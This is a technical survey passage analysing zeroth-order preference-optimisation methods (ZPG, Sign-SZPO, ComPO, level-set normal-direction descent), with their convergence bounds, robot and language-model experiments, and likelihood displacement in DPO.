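3. Ask M people about each pair, and record the fraction p who prefer the perturbed policy's run.
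4. Convert each fraction into a difference in return with the inverse of the link function, σ⁻¹(p). Average the N results and call the average Δ.
5. Move to x + η(d/h)Δu.

For the Bradley–Terry model, σ⁻¹(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). If 73 of 100 people prefer the perturbed policy's run, that run's return was higher by about 1. If 40 of 100 prefer the perturbed policy's run in the next pair, its return was lower by about 0.4. The average difference is 0.3, and dividing by h = 0.1 gives a rate of increase in return of about 3 along u.

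ZPG evaluates the risky policy correctly. The differences in return are 4, 1 and −1, and their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.25, which is the true advantage.

This works only if the judges sometimes disagree. If everyone prefers the same run, p is 1 and the formula gives infinity. Zhang and Ying therefore trim the fractions, to between 0.001 and 0.999 in their experiments, which limits the estimated difference to 6.9. Perfect judges would always agree, so every fraction would be trimmed to one of these two limits, and ZPG would be using only which run was better, not by how much.

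ZPG also requires knowing the whole link function. Lu and colleagues' method for noisy comparisons requires only the function's slope at zero, but its judge compares the settings directly, so there is no randomness from trajectories to average out.

### The convergence rate of ZPG

Suppose returns lie between 0 and B and the search makes T updates. If f is smooth and M is at least of order B², the expected value of ‖∇f‖² at a randomly chosen policy from the search is of order

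Bd/T + d²√(ln M)/√M + Bd√d/√N.

- Bd/T is the error of any zeroth-order search that has made only T updates. It would remain even if the program could read off average returns exactly.
- The term with M comes from the judges. A finite panel gives only an estimate of p, and because the link is curved, errors in p don't cancel after the conversion to returns.
- The term with N comes from luck in the runs.

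Unlike in the theorem for ZO-RankSGD, the search radius h can't shrink towards zero as T grows. The estimate divides by h, so a tiny h would magnify the errors from the judges and the runs. Zhang and Ying set h² in proportion to the larger of 1/√M and B/√(dN).

To get ‖∇f‖² below ε, all three terms must be of order ε, which takes about d⁸B³/ε⁵ judgements in total, up to a logarithmic factor. For 100 parameters, d⁸ alone is 10¹⁶. The total is an upper bound and probably loose. When judges compare settings directly, the number of comparisons needed by the method of Chen and colleagues grows only as d².

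The experiments used fewer judgements than that, but still far more than people could supply. Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a 5 × 5 grid with rewards on some squares, where every move had a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. The policy had 100 parameters. With 1,000 updates, 1,000 pairs per update and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, the search used a billion judgements.

ZPG reached an average return of 1.94. A reward model combined with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 1.80, and online DPO, which keeps collecting pairs from the current policy, reached 1.71. Each figure has a margin of 0.09, so the lead over the reward model is small. Ordinary DPO ended at −4.13, partly because its formula assumes that an action fully determines the next state. This is true of a language model, which appends a word to the text, but not of an agent that may slip in the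 wrong direction.

### Sign-SZPO: a majority vote

Sign-SZPO doesn't need to know the link function. It draws a list v of d independent standard normal numbers and has the judge compare the policies x and x + hv. In each of N comparisons, the judge sees a batch of D new runs from each policy and names the better batch. If the perturbed policy wins the majority, the program moves to x + ηv. If it loses, the program moves the opposite way, to x − ηv. (The dueling bandit method of 2009 stays at x instead.)

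If the vote is right and h is small, the step moves an average of 0.80η in the direction that increases the return fastest. But its total length is about η√d, or 77η with 6,000 weights, so a typical step points 89.4° away from that direction.

A majority vote brings back the problem of the risky policy. Zhang and Ying measure it with a quantity they call distinguishability, written here as δ_D for batches of D runs. It is the smallest gap with the following property: whenever two policies' average returns differ by at least δ_D, the judge favours the better one by a margin over a coin flip that averages at least

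½ · [σ(gap/2) − ½].

(The paper's definition uses "maximum" where it must mean the smallest such gap.) For gaps below δ_D there is no such guarantee, and the votes may favour the worse policy.

If the risky policy in the example earns a return of 2 more often and gambles less often, its average return rises. A perfect judge who sees one run of each policy favours the risky one only when its advantage exceeds 0.375, so δ₁ is at least 0.375. For a Bradley–Terry judge, the threshold is 0.277. If the link is linear over the whole range of returns, δ_D is zero for every batch size. For other links, δ_D shrinks at least as fast as B/√D, up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the runs per batch halves the bound.

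With a more reliable judge, the program needs fewer votes to find out which policy wins more comparisons, but that policy is less certain to have the higher average return.

### Neither too near nor too far

With a suitable series of step sizes, the expected length of the gradient at a randomly chosen policy from the search is, up to logarithms, of order

√(Bd/T) + (r_N + δ_D)/h + hd.

Here r_N = σ⁻¹(½ + √(2/N)) is the gap that N votes can resolve. For the Bradley–Terry model, it is 0.58 with 100 votes and 0.057 with 10,000.

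The last two terms determine the search radius, with the same trade-off as for images: curvature misleads the comparison if h is too large (the term hd), and noise does if h is too small. Here the noise includes luck as well as the judges' errors. The two terms are equal when h² = (r_N + δ_D)/d, and the bound is then of order

√d · [√(B/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √δ_D],

where σ′(0) is the slope of the link at zero. Unless δ_D happens to be zero, more updates and more votes can't push this below √(d·δ_D). Only larger batches can.

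The two bounds grow as follows, ignoring logarithms:

| Aim | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the gradient's length | 1,024 times the judgements, 64 times the runs | 64 times the judgements, 1,024 times the runs |
| Same accuracy with twice the parameters | 256 times the judgements, 16 times the runs | 8 times the judgements, 32 times the runs |

Sign-SZPO needs far fewer extra judgements, but each one becomes harder. Halving the gradient's length would require the judge to compare batches 16 times as large.

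The user has to find the best h by trial and error, because it depends on the link and on δ_D, which the user doesn't know. With human judges, every trial would require another round of comparisons.

### HalfCheetah and Hopper

Zhang and Ying compared five methods on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and about 6,000 weights. Before the methods were applied, the policy learned to imitate 30 runs by a larger network that had learned each task from the true reward.

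Each of the search's 1,000 updates used one pair of 1,000-step runs, on which 101 simulated judges voted. So N and D were both 1, which the theorem doesn't cover, since r_N is infinite or undefined for eight votes or fewer. Zhang and Ying attribute the good results to the simulators being mostly deterministic, which leaves little randomness to average out. They also passed Sign-SZPO's directions to AdamW, a standard optimiser that combines each new direction with earlier ones.

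One group of judges had a logistic link and the other a linear one. ZPG, DPO and the reward model always assumed a logistic link. The evolution strategy simply mutates the policy and keeps the version the judges prefer. The table gives the average final return over 50 random seeds, with confidence intervals.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
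|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 ± 96 | 1,542 ± 107 | 3,055 ± 90 | 3,006 ± 94 |
| ZPG | 1,734 ± 73 | 1,346 ± 44 | 3,079 ± 86 | 2,831 ± 101 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 ± 36 | 224 ± 40 | 1,858 ± 131 | 1,443 ± 115 |
| Online DPO | 537 ± 45 | 305 ± 51 | 1,250 ± 46 | 1,213 ± 35 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 ± 78 | −37 ± 57 | 195 ± 27 | 195 ± 26 |

Sign-SZPO and ZPG did far better than the other three methods in every test. ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO on HalfCheetah when its assumed link was right, but Sign-SZPO did better on both robots when that link was wrong. Changing the link lowered ZPG's score by 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's score fell by less than 50 on each.

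Zhang and Ying attribute the losses to the wrong link. That is plausible for ZPG, because the wrong link can preserve which policy is better but distort the size of the difference, which makes the steps the wrong length. But the two groups of judges also differed in accuracy. On HalfCheetah, a single logistic judge identifies a run that is 100 points better 57% of the time, and a single linear judge 55%. The evolution strategy uses no link function, yet it lost 415 points on Hopper, so some of the decline must have another cause, such as noisier answers.

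The panel also made the feedback much more reliable than one person's would be. For that gap of 100 points, the majority of 101 logistic judges is right about 93% of the time. This gave Sign-SZPO no special advantage, since the other methods could use the exact share of votes, but the results are for a very reliable judge.

Zhang and Ying varied the number of pairs per update from 1 to 64 on CartPole, a simpler task in which a cart balances a pole. More pairs gave faster improvement over 200 updates, which agrees with the theory. But 64 pairs take 64 times as many runs as one pair, so the test doesn't show how best to use a fixed number of comparisons.

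### Why the reward model did so badly

The policy trained with the reward model performed worse than the imitation policy it started from, even though its predicted reward had gone up. This is the over-optimisation described earlier, and the design of the test made it likely. The reward model learned only from runs of the starting policy, which made up half of this method's runs. It then scored the policy as it changed, without new preferences to correct it.

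Reward models have done much better on such robots under other conditions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained eight simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper among them, with 700 human answers per task. They report that between 15 minutes and five hours of a person's time was enough to learn most of their tasks, which also included Atari games. Their procedure differed from the 2026 baseline in several ways:

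- People compared clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs, so each answer told the reward model which few movements were good.
- The program kept asking about the current policy's behaviour and updating the reward model, which Christiano and colleagues found helped to stop the policy from exploiting its errors.
- The reward model allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so it didn't rely on a purely logistic link.
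- People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the reward model scored the rest.

The last difference matters most for interpreting the table. To make the comparison fair, Zhang and Ying gave every method about the same number of runs. This is sensible when robot runs are the limiting resource, but when human attention is the limiting resource, it removes the main benefit of a reward model.

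The variety of the data matters too. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) fits reward models to runs from an agent at 500 evenly spaced points in its first million training steps, so the runs include both clumsy and skilled behaviour. The models learn from 100,000 comparisons among these runs. Simulated judges can easily provide that many, but the baseline in the table had far fewer.

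The test supports only the conclusion that searching directly is much better than fitting a reward model first when the network is small, there are about a thousand pairs of whole runs, and the reward model is never updated. The result is weak evidence about language models, where the reward model starts from a network already trained on text. Zhang and Ying describe the experiments as a proof of concept and leave real human feedback for future work.

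### What it would ask of people

Human preference data exists for these robots, but the preferences are between clips. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes sets of 100 or 500 questions in which people compared three-second, 100-step clips. *PrefMoE* (2026) evaluates reward models for HalfCheetah and Hopper on crowdsourced labels. Sign-SZPO needs a live judge, so it can't learn from stored answers like these.

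At the speed of those clips, a run of 1,000 steps lasts 30 seconds, so a pair takes a minute to watch. One person would need about 17 hours to judge the 1,000 pairs in the HalfCheetah test, and the full panel of 101 would need almost 1,700 hours in total. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds per question, so 700 answers took less than an hour.

### Splitting the weights or changing fewer of them

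Testing several parts of the policy separately can make each update more informative. Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization*, divide the weights among K agents, such as small devices with little memory. Each agent changes every weight in its own block by +h or −h, where h is fixed, and asks its own panel whether the result is better. It sends the answer to the other agents as a single bit, +1 or −1. The agents combine the K answers into one step, which can point in any of 2^K directions instead of two.

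For a fixed total number of runs, Wang and colleagues' bound is the same for any number of agents K. K agents need only 1/K as many updates, so splitting the work saves time, but it does not reduce the number of comparisons. The returns being compared also become closer, because each agent changes fewer weights, which usually changes the return less. On four simulated robots with simulated panels, the method did better than a version in which each agent perturbs the whole policy and a server averages the results.

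Another option is to keep the policy's weights fixed and search a much shorter list of numbers. *Prompt-Tuning Decision Transformer with Preference Ranking* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) does this with ZO-RankSGD. A decision transformer is a neural network that chooses actions the way a language model chooses words, by continuing a sequence, in this case one of states, actions and the return still to be earned. The user specifies the task with a prompt, a short extract from a run of that task placed at the start of the sequence. Hu and colleagues adjusted only the numbers in the prompt. For HalfCheetah, a five-step prompt has 120 numbers (17 measurements, six motor commands and one return for each step). The prompt generally amounted to about 0.03% of the model's parameters.

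On four groups of new tasks, tuning the prompt raised the average score from 445.3 to 450.3, compared with 450.0 for retraining the whole network. These gains are small, and most are within the variation between runs with three random seeds. Prompt tuning had a clearer advantage when there were only 32 to 256 examples of the new task, probably because it adjusts too few numbers to overfit as badly. But it depended heavily on the starting prompt. In a task where the robot has to run at a set speed, the score (higher is better) was about −42 when the search started from an expert's run and −50 when it started from a random one.

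The program sorted the prompts by their exact reward, or by how closely the network's actions matched recorded ones, so no person ranked anything in this study either. Hu and colleagues suggest that people could do the ranking instead, but say they have not tried this.

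## ComPO: comparisons built from stored preference pairs

ComPO (comparison-based preference optimisation) searches the weights of a language model without a live judge. It uses stored pairs of answers, like those DPO learns from, and derives each comparison from the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues designed it to repair a fault in DPO (*ComPO*, 2025) and extended it in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026).

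### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. Suppose both start with a probability of 10%. If the preferred answer falls to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the ratio rises from 1 to 5 and the loss improves, although the model now gives the preferred answer half as often. The other 14 percentage points go to answers outside the pair.

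In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they mean the opposite. They produced catastrophic displacement using one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

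This happens because a model scores a word by taking the inner product of the word's vector with a vector representing the text so far. Training on this pair moves the text's vector along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Their shared negative meaning largely cancels, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

A toy version with vectors of one number shows the effect. The difference between "No" (−1) and "Never" (−2) is +1, so training pushes the text's number up. If it rises by 1, invented starting probabilities change as follows:

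| Word | Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 85% | 68% |
| Never | −2 | 10% | 3% |
| Yes | +1 | 5% | 29% |

"No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so DPO counts this as progress.

The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used direct preference learning to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal vectors prevented the drop.

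### Pairs that are close in likelihood

Removing noisy pairs also removes anything the model could have learned from them. Chen and colleagues keep these pairs but train on them differently. They call a pair noisy if the starting model's log-likelihoods for its two answers differ by at most 3. This means neither answer is more than about 20 times as likely as the other. For 200-word answers, that is an average difference of at most about 1.5% per word.

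A pair can be "noisy" even if its label is correct and its answers differ, since "Yes" and "No" at 50% probability each would qualify. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is cruder than the one based on internal vectors, though it takes less computation. DPO gave about the same results without the noisy pairs as it did on the full set.

### How the model's own likelihoods answer the query

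ComPO adds a small random perturbation to the weights and recomputes the log-likelihoods of both stored answers. The perturbed model counts as better only if the preferred answer becomes more likely and the other less likely. In one pair that Chen and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-likelihoods start at −46.76 for the preferred answer and −47.41 for the other. The table gives four invented perturbations.

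| Preferred answer | Other answer | Gap (0.65 at the start) | ComPO's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −46.70 | −47.50 | 0.80 | better |
| −46.60 | −47.35 | 0.75 | not better |
| −46.80 | −47.60 | 0.80 | not better |
| −46.90 | −47.30 | 0.40 | not better |

DPO would favour the first three, because the gap between the two answers widens in each. ComPO rejects the second, in which both answers become more likely, and the third, which is likelihood displacement.

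Each verdict is a one-bit answer, and ComPO combines many of them with SCOBO's estimator. For small perturbations, one can work out where the resulting step points on average. Let a be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-likelihood and b the gradient of the other's. The perturbations that count as better lie within 90° of a and more than 90° from b. They fill a wedge that is symmetric about

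a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖,

so the average step points that way. If θ is the angle between a and b, a short step in this direction raises the preferred answer's log-likelihood in proportion to ‖a‖(1 − cos θ) and lowers the other's in proportion to ‖b‖(1 − cos θ). A DPO step on the same pair follows a − b instead, which lowers the preferred answer whenever ‖b‖ cos θ is greater than ‖a‖. ComPO therefore avoids displacement on the pair by giving the two gradients equal weight.

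The same calculation shows that ComPO doesn't strictly need a zeroth-order method. The likelihoods are differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation could compute a and b exactly, though it would use more memory than the perturbations do.

### The practical version

Perturbing billions of weights would be too expensive, so Chen and colleagues simplify the method:

1. Run DPO on the clean pairs.
2. Take 100 noisy pairs. For each one, try 1,600 to 1,800 perturbations of the output layer, which turns the model's last internal vector into word scores, and leave all other weights alone.
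3. Skip the pair if 20% or fewer of the perturbations count as better.
4. Otherwise add up the votes, rescale the sum to length 1, set its small entries to zero, and take a step proportional to the share of perturbations that counted as better.

As a side effect, the third rule makes ComPO filter out some of the difficult pairs after all. For small perturbations, the share that counts as better is θ/360°, so the rule skips pairs whose gradients are 72° or less apart. The answers in these pairs pull the weights in similar directions, and similar answers are the main source of displacement. For the first ten noisy pairs, the average number of successful perturbations ranged from 242 to 591. If the total was the usual 1,600, three of the ten pairs fell below the cut-off.

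The estimated direction is also extremely noisy. The output layer of Mistral-7B has about 130 million weights, and with gradients at right angles, the sum of 1,600 votes is about 89.9° from the ideal direction. The threshold in the fourth step can't remove much of this noise. About 1.2% of the entries in a random vector of the same size would exceed it, close to the 1.18% that Chen and colleagues report. So chance mostly determines which weights change. The step can still help the pair, because its small useful component is several times larger than in a purely random step.

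On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on one pair with the larger of two step sizes raised the preferred answer's log-likelihood from −46.761 to −46.728 and lowered the rejected answer's from −47.410 to −47.520. The likelihoods moved in the intended direction or stayed the same in all reported trials on this model and on Gemma-2-9B. The 2025 paper describes the results for Mistral-7B as mixed. This check covers only the pair used for training. Repeating the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues would be a stronger test, but Chen and colleagues report no refusal rates.

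### A theorem with an impossible condition

The convergence theorem covers the basic version, which perturbs all weights and solves SCOBO's constrained problem exactly. It assumes a hidden objective f with three properties:

- f is smooth and bounded below.
- Its gradient is sparse in SCOBO's sense, with about s weights that matter.
- ComPO's verdict is "better" exactly when f has decreased.

If f starts at most Δ above its lowest value and has smoothness constant L, the method finds a point with ‖∇f‖ < ε with high probability after a number of comparisons of order

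(LΔ/ε²) · s·log(2d/s),

apart from a further logarithmic term. Halving ε thus takes about four times as many comparisons, and the number of weights d matters only through the logarithm. Unlike SCOBO's theorem, this one doesn't require convexity. The 2026 proof also drops the assumption, shared by SCOBO and the 2025 version, that wrong answers are independent of the test direction.

The sparsity condition is strict. Even if the unknown constant in the theorem were 1, 1,600 perturbations would be enough only if at most about 110 weights mattered, out of 130 million output weights.

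The third condition is worse, because in general no function f can satisfy it. Consider three versions of a model:

| Version | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 10% |

Going from A to B raises both probabilities and going back lowers both, so neither counts as better and f must be equal at A and B. The same holds for B and C. But C counts as better than A, since the preferred answer is more likely at C and the other answer less likely, so f must also be lower at C than at A, which contradicts the two equalities.

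The condition can hold if the two stored answers are the only possible ones, because then one can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely. But likelihood displacement can't happen in that case. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why ComPO works on language models. The wedge calculation gives a more modest justification by showing that a short enough step improves both likelihoods on average.

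### Benchmark scores

Chen and colleagues measured answer quality with three benchmarks that use versions of GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 reports how often the judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard reports the win rate against an older version of GPT-4, without correcting for length. MT-Bench scores answers to a question and its follow-up out of ten.

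The main results table in both papers gives the best of five ComPO runs, but only the 2025 paper says so. It also reports the averages, which make a fairer comparison with DPO:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate: DPO | ComPO, average | ComPO, best run | Arena-Hard: DPO, then ComPO average | MT-Bench: DPO, then ComPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 11.0% | 11.7% | 2.9%, 3.0% | 5.79, 5.70 |
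| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 14.4%, 9.9% | 5.86, 7.66 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 4.7% | 5.4% | 12.1%, 11.5% | 6.23, 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 34.2% | 35.8% | 22.9%, 22.8% | 7.93, 7.99 |

The average gain in length-controlled win rate ranges from 0.5 to 1.6 points across the four models, about half the gain in the best runs. For two of the models, the average gain is no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

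Mistral-7B Instruct's results on the other benchmarks are odd. Its Arena-Hard score falls by almost a third, which Chen and colleagues attribute to shorter answers (468 on average, against 513 for DPO). Its MT-Bench score rises by 1.8 points, while no other model's changes by more than 0.2. It is surprising that updating the output layer on 100 pairs would raise the score so much, and the papers don't explain it.

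ComPO also improved models trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 40.2% to 42.3% for Mistral-7B Instruct, from 48.7% to 49.5% for Llama-3-8B Instruct, and from 60.4% to 62.4% for Gemma-2-9B.

### What the ablations show

Chen and colleagues varied the settings on Mistral-7B Instruct. Without ComPO, the model trained on clean pairs had a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%.

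| Change | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| 800, 1,600, 3,300 or 5,400 perturbations per pair | 24.7%, 25.0%, 25.9%, 26.5% |
| Keeping 100%, 6%, 1% or 0.15% of the entries in each step | 23.4%, 26.1%, 25.9%, 23.8% |
| Perturbing one layer or three | 25.0%, 26.0% |
| 100 or 300 noisy pairs | 25.9%, 26.3% |

Using nearly seven times as many perturbations adds only 1.8 points. Without the threshold, ComPO does slightly worse than no ComPO at all. The threshold may help because it finds the weights that matter, or because it makes the steps smaller, since keeping only the largest 1% of the entries of a mostly random vector cuts its length to about a third. Testing shorter steps without a threshold would separate the two explanations. Another useful control would be an ordinary gradient step on the output layer with the same 100 pairs, but neither paper reports one.

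ComPO needed about 23 GB of memory per GPU for Llama-3-8B, compared with 77 GB for DPO, though on different hardware. Running 600 perturbations of Mistral-7B took 50 seconds on 30 GPUs in parallel. At that rate, 100 pairs with 1,600 perturbations each would take about 3.7 hours.

### Limiting drift with unlabelled answers

The 2026 paper adds an online version. Unlike online DPO, it collects no new preferences, and the model's new answers serve only to measure drift. In each round the current model answers a few prompts, and the program computes how much more likely these answers are under the current model than under the reference model, as an average log-ratio per token (a word or piece of a word). If this average D exceeds a limit D₀, the program shortens the step from γ to

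γ/(1 + ρ(D − D₀)),

where ρ sets the strength of the brake. With ρ = 10 and D at 0.1 above the limit, the step halves. The program can also return to pairs that recently passed the 20% rule and test them with fresh perturbations.

| Model | DPO | Offline ComPO | With the brake | With the brake and repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Base | 15.3% | 16.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 11.7% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
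| Gemma-3-4B | 38.3% | 40.0% | 42.1% | 42.6% |

These are length-controlled win rates judged by GPT-4.1, and Chen and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs. The brake can only shorten steps, so if the other settings stayed the same, the offline steps were probably too long.

ComPO's theorem applies to a stricter version of the method, which rejects any step that would take the policy beyond a fixed KL divergence from the reference model. It shows that the resulting policy falls short of the best policy within that limit by at most C√err, where err is the mean squared error of the policy's implicit reward differences. C limits how much more likely any answer can be under a permitted policy than under the reference model. The theorem doesn't show that ComPO makes err small, and it doesn't cover the version in the table.

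### What ComPO saves by having no live judge

ComPO needs human input only once, to label the stored pairs. After that, nobody reads the perturbed models' outputs. A run with 100 pairs and 1,600 perturbations per pair makes 160,000 comparisons, which would take a person about 444 hours at ten seconds each.

The model's likelihoods can also reveal differences that no reader could detect. The perturbations of Mistral-7B have length 0.0005, spread over 130 million weights, so the perturbed models would usually write the same text as the original. A live judge would need a much larger search radius, which would reduce accuracy.

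In exchange, ComPO can't learn anything about the model's new behaviour. If training gives the model a bad habit that appears in none of the stored answers, no comparison will penalise it. The stored answers can also be very different from what the model writes. A log-likelihood of −46.76 means that the model would produce that exact answer about once in 2 × 10²⁰ attempts. Raising this probability by 3% matters only if it also makes similar answers more likely, which the comparison doesn't measure.

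### Searches that use fresh outputs

Other recent work does evaluate what perturbed language models write, but with numerical scores. *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (Galatolo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the weights of Llama 3.2 1B in two opposite directions and scores the outputs with a reward model. To make the search less random, each training iteration starts with perturbations close to the previous iteration's overall change. In one iteration on conversation, the method raised the reward by 0.25 in 80 minutes with a peak memory of 12 GB, while RLOO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it by 0.5 in five hours with a peak of 18.5 GB. The paper judges quality mainly by the reward model's score, and it reports that the method is very sensitive to the search radius and step size.

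Evolution strategies have scaled further. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results from searching billions of weights at once. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), some versions replace the perturbed models' scores with ranks before the update, so a judge who could rank whole models would give these versions all the feedback they need.

In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolve 32 sets of small add-on weights for Mistral-7B over 50 generations. In each generation, every set answers 256 prompts, and a reward model and a safety classifier score the answers. The full run produces about 410,000 answers, far too many for a person to compare.

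So far, AI judges that compare fresh outputs have mostly guided searches over prompts and programs. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a fixed language model compares the outputs of a current prompt and a modified one on three examples, and the modified prompt is kept if it wins at least as often as it loses. Results varied widely. With Qwen3-8B, a version that used only the judge's verdicts during the search scored 60% on one fact-checking task, where a search with numerical rewards scored 50%. On a question-answering task, the judge-only version scored 59% and the search with numerical rewards scored 77%. The judge-only version also needed labelled examples to choose the final prompt. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) treats the choice between prompts as a dueling bandit problem and also uses an AI judge.

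*Elo-Evolve* (2026) does change the weights. It trains a 7-billion-parameter model on wins and losses against other language models, without a Bradley–Terry reward model, but it doesn't compare perturbed copies of the model being trained.

| Work | What changes | Feedback on fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ComPO | weights | none, except to measure drift |
| Galatolo and colleagues | weights | scores from a reward model |
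| *EvoPref* | add-on weights | scores from several models |
| Liu and colleagues | prompts or code | comparisons by an AI judge |
| *Elo-Evolve* | weights | wins and losses against other models |

None of these methods trains a language model by perturbing its weights, having a person or an AI judge compare the perturbed copies' outputs, and updating the weights from those judgments alone. Zhang and Ying's algorithms would do this in principle, but their experiments used a small grid and simulated robots. Galatolo and colleagues consider Zhang and Ying's earlier method, ZPG, impractical for language models because it converges too slowly.

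## Rankings with no fixed score behind them

Every theorem so far assumes that the judge's answers are based on some function f, and ComPO's theorem assumes an f that generally can't exist. But a judge may have no particular function in mind, may change preferences between rounds, or may have preferences that no function can represent.

### Level sets instead of values

Scheinberg and Xiong start from the three functions of the distance r from the origin that produce the same rankings: r, log(r + 1), and a splice of the two. The usual measures of success can give different results for the same point depending on the function. The slope of log(r + 1) is 1/(r + 1), so any point more than 99 units from the minimum has a gradient norm below 0.01 and would count as nearly stationary, while the slope of r at that point is 1.

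All three functions have the same level sets, which are circles around the origin. Scheinberg and Xiong therefore define everything through level sets:

- The **level set** of x contains every setting that the judge considers exactly as good as x.
- The **normal direction** at x is the direction of length 1 at right angles to the level set, pointing towards worse settings. It replaces the gradient. If a smooth f exists, it is the gradient's direction.
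- The **level-set optimality gap** is the shortest distance between the best setting and the level set of x.
- The **regularity radius** measures how flat the level set is at x. It is the radius of the largest ball that can touch x from the better side without containing anything worse than x, and from the other side without containing anything better.

For f = x₁² + 100x₂², the level set through (10, 0) is an ellipse that extends 10 units from the origin along the first axis and 1 unit along the second. The point (10, 0) is 10 units from the minimum, but its gap is 1, because the judge ranks it equal to (0, 1), which is 1 unit from the minimum. The regularity radius is 0.1, because the ellipse bends sharply at its tip.

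Like a small gradient, a small regularity radius can indicate that the best setting is near, since level sets often bend more sharply there. The gradient of t³ is zero at t = 0 even though that point isn't an optimum. The regularity radius avoids this false signal because it is infinite there, with everything to the left better and everything to the right worse.

### Finding the directions that make no difference

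Scheinberg and Xiong's estimator estimates the normal direction indirectly, by searching for d − 1 mutually perpendicular directions along which x gets neither better nor worse. The normal direction lies along the only line perpendicular to all of them.

1. Choose two perpendicular directions and work in the plane they span. Find one direction that makes x better and another, at most 90° away, that makes it worse.
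2. Test the direction halfway between them and keep the half in which the answer changes. Repeat until the remaining angle is tiny. Its middle is almost level.
3. Take the direction in this plane at right angles to the level one, pair it with an unused axis, and repeat the search in the new plane.
4. After d − 1 planes, one direction remains. A last comparison shows which way along it is uphill.

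Suppose the normal direction is (2, 3, 6)/7. In the plane of the first two axes, the level direction is (3, −2, 0), and the direction perpendicular to it is (2, 3, 0). In the plane of (2, 3, 0) and the third axis, the level direction is (12, 18, −13), and the direction perpendicular to it is (2, 3, 6).

To get within ε of the normal direction, the estimator needs at most

(d − 1) · ⌈log₂(51√(d − 1)/ε)⌉ + 1

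comparisons, which is of order d·log(d/ε). For 100 parameters, that is 1,189 comparisons for an error of 0.2 and 1,585 for an error of 0.01, somewhat more than the earlier bisection methods used. The lower bound is of order d·log(1/ε). The difference arises because small errors in the d − 1 level directions add up, so each must be accurate to about ε/√d. With 100 parameters, this costs three or four extra comparisons per direction.

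The candidates must also be very close to x. The guarantee allows a search radius up to ε/(8√(d − 1)) times the regularity radius, or about 1/400 of it for 100 parameters and an error of 0.2. That is roughly d times the radius Zhang and Li's method allows, but a person would still struggle to tell the candidates apart.

The regularity radius is usually unknown. If preferences are convex, the program can find a suitable h by halving it whenever x + hu and x − hu are both worse than x. This version needs about twice as many comparisons.

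### Normal direction descent

The optimiser built on this estimator repeatedly steps a fixed distance η against the normal direction and keeps the best setting visited. If it starts at a distance D from the best setting and takes K steps with η = D/√K, exact normal directions would reduce the level-set gap to D/√K. With estimated directions, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of dD²/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 parameters and a target gap of D/10, the published settings give 600 steps and up to 1.1 million comparisons, which would take a person about 3,100 hours at ten seconds each.

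Scheinberg and Xiong prove that a method that moves only along combinations of the normal directions it has seen cannot guarantee a gap below 3D/(4√(K + 1)). The accelerated method of Richtárik and Mahran is faster because it assumes a fixed smoothness constant, whereas the hard example in this proof becomes less smooth as K grows. With few parameters, a cutting-plane method may be better. It uses each normal direction to rule out everything on the uphill side of x, and the number of comparisons it needs grows as d² but only logarithmically with the accuracy.

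These results need several assumptions:

- The judge never errs. Majority votes can correct a fixed error rate, but noise that depends on the difference in scores would bring back the function that the theory is meant to do without.
- The judge can compare any two settings, and the answers are transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Ties occur only along thin surfaces, never throughout a whole region.
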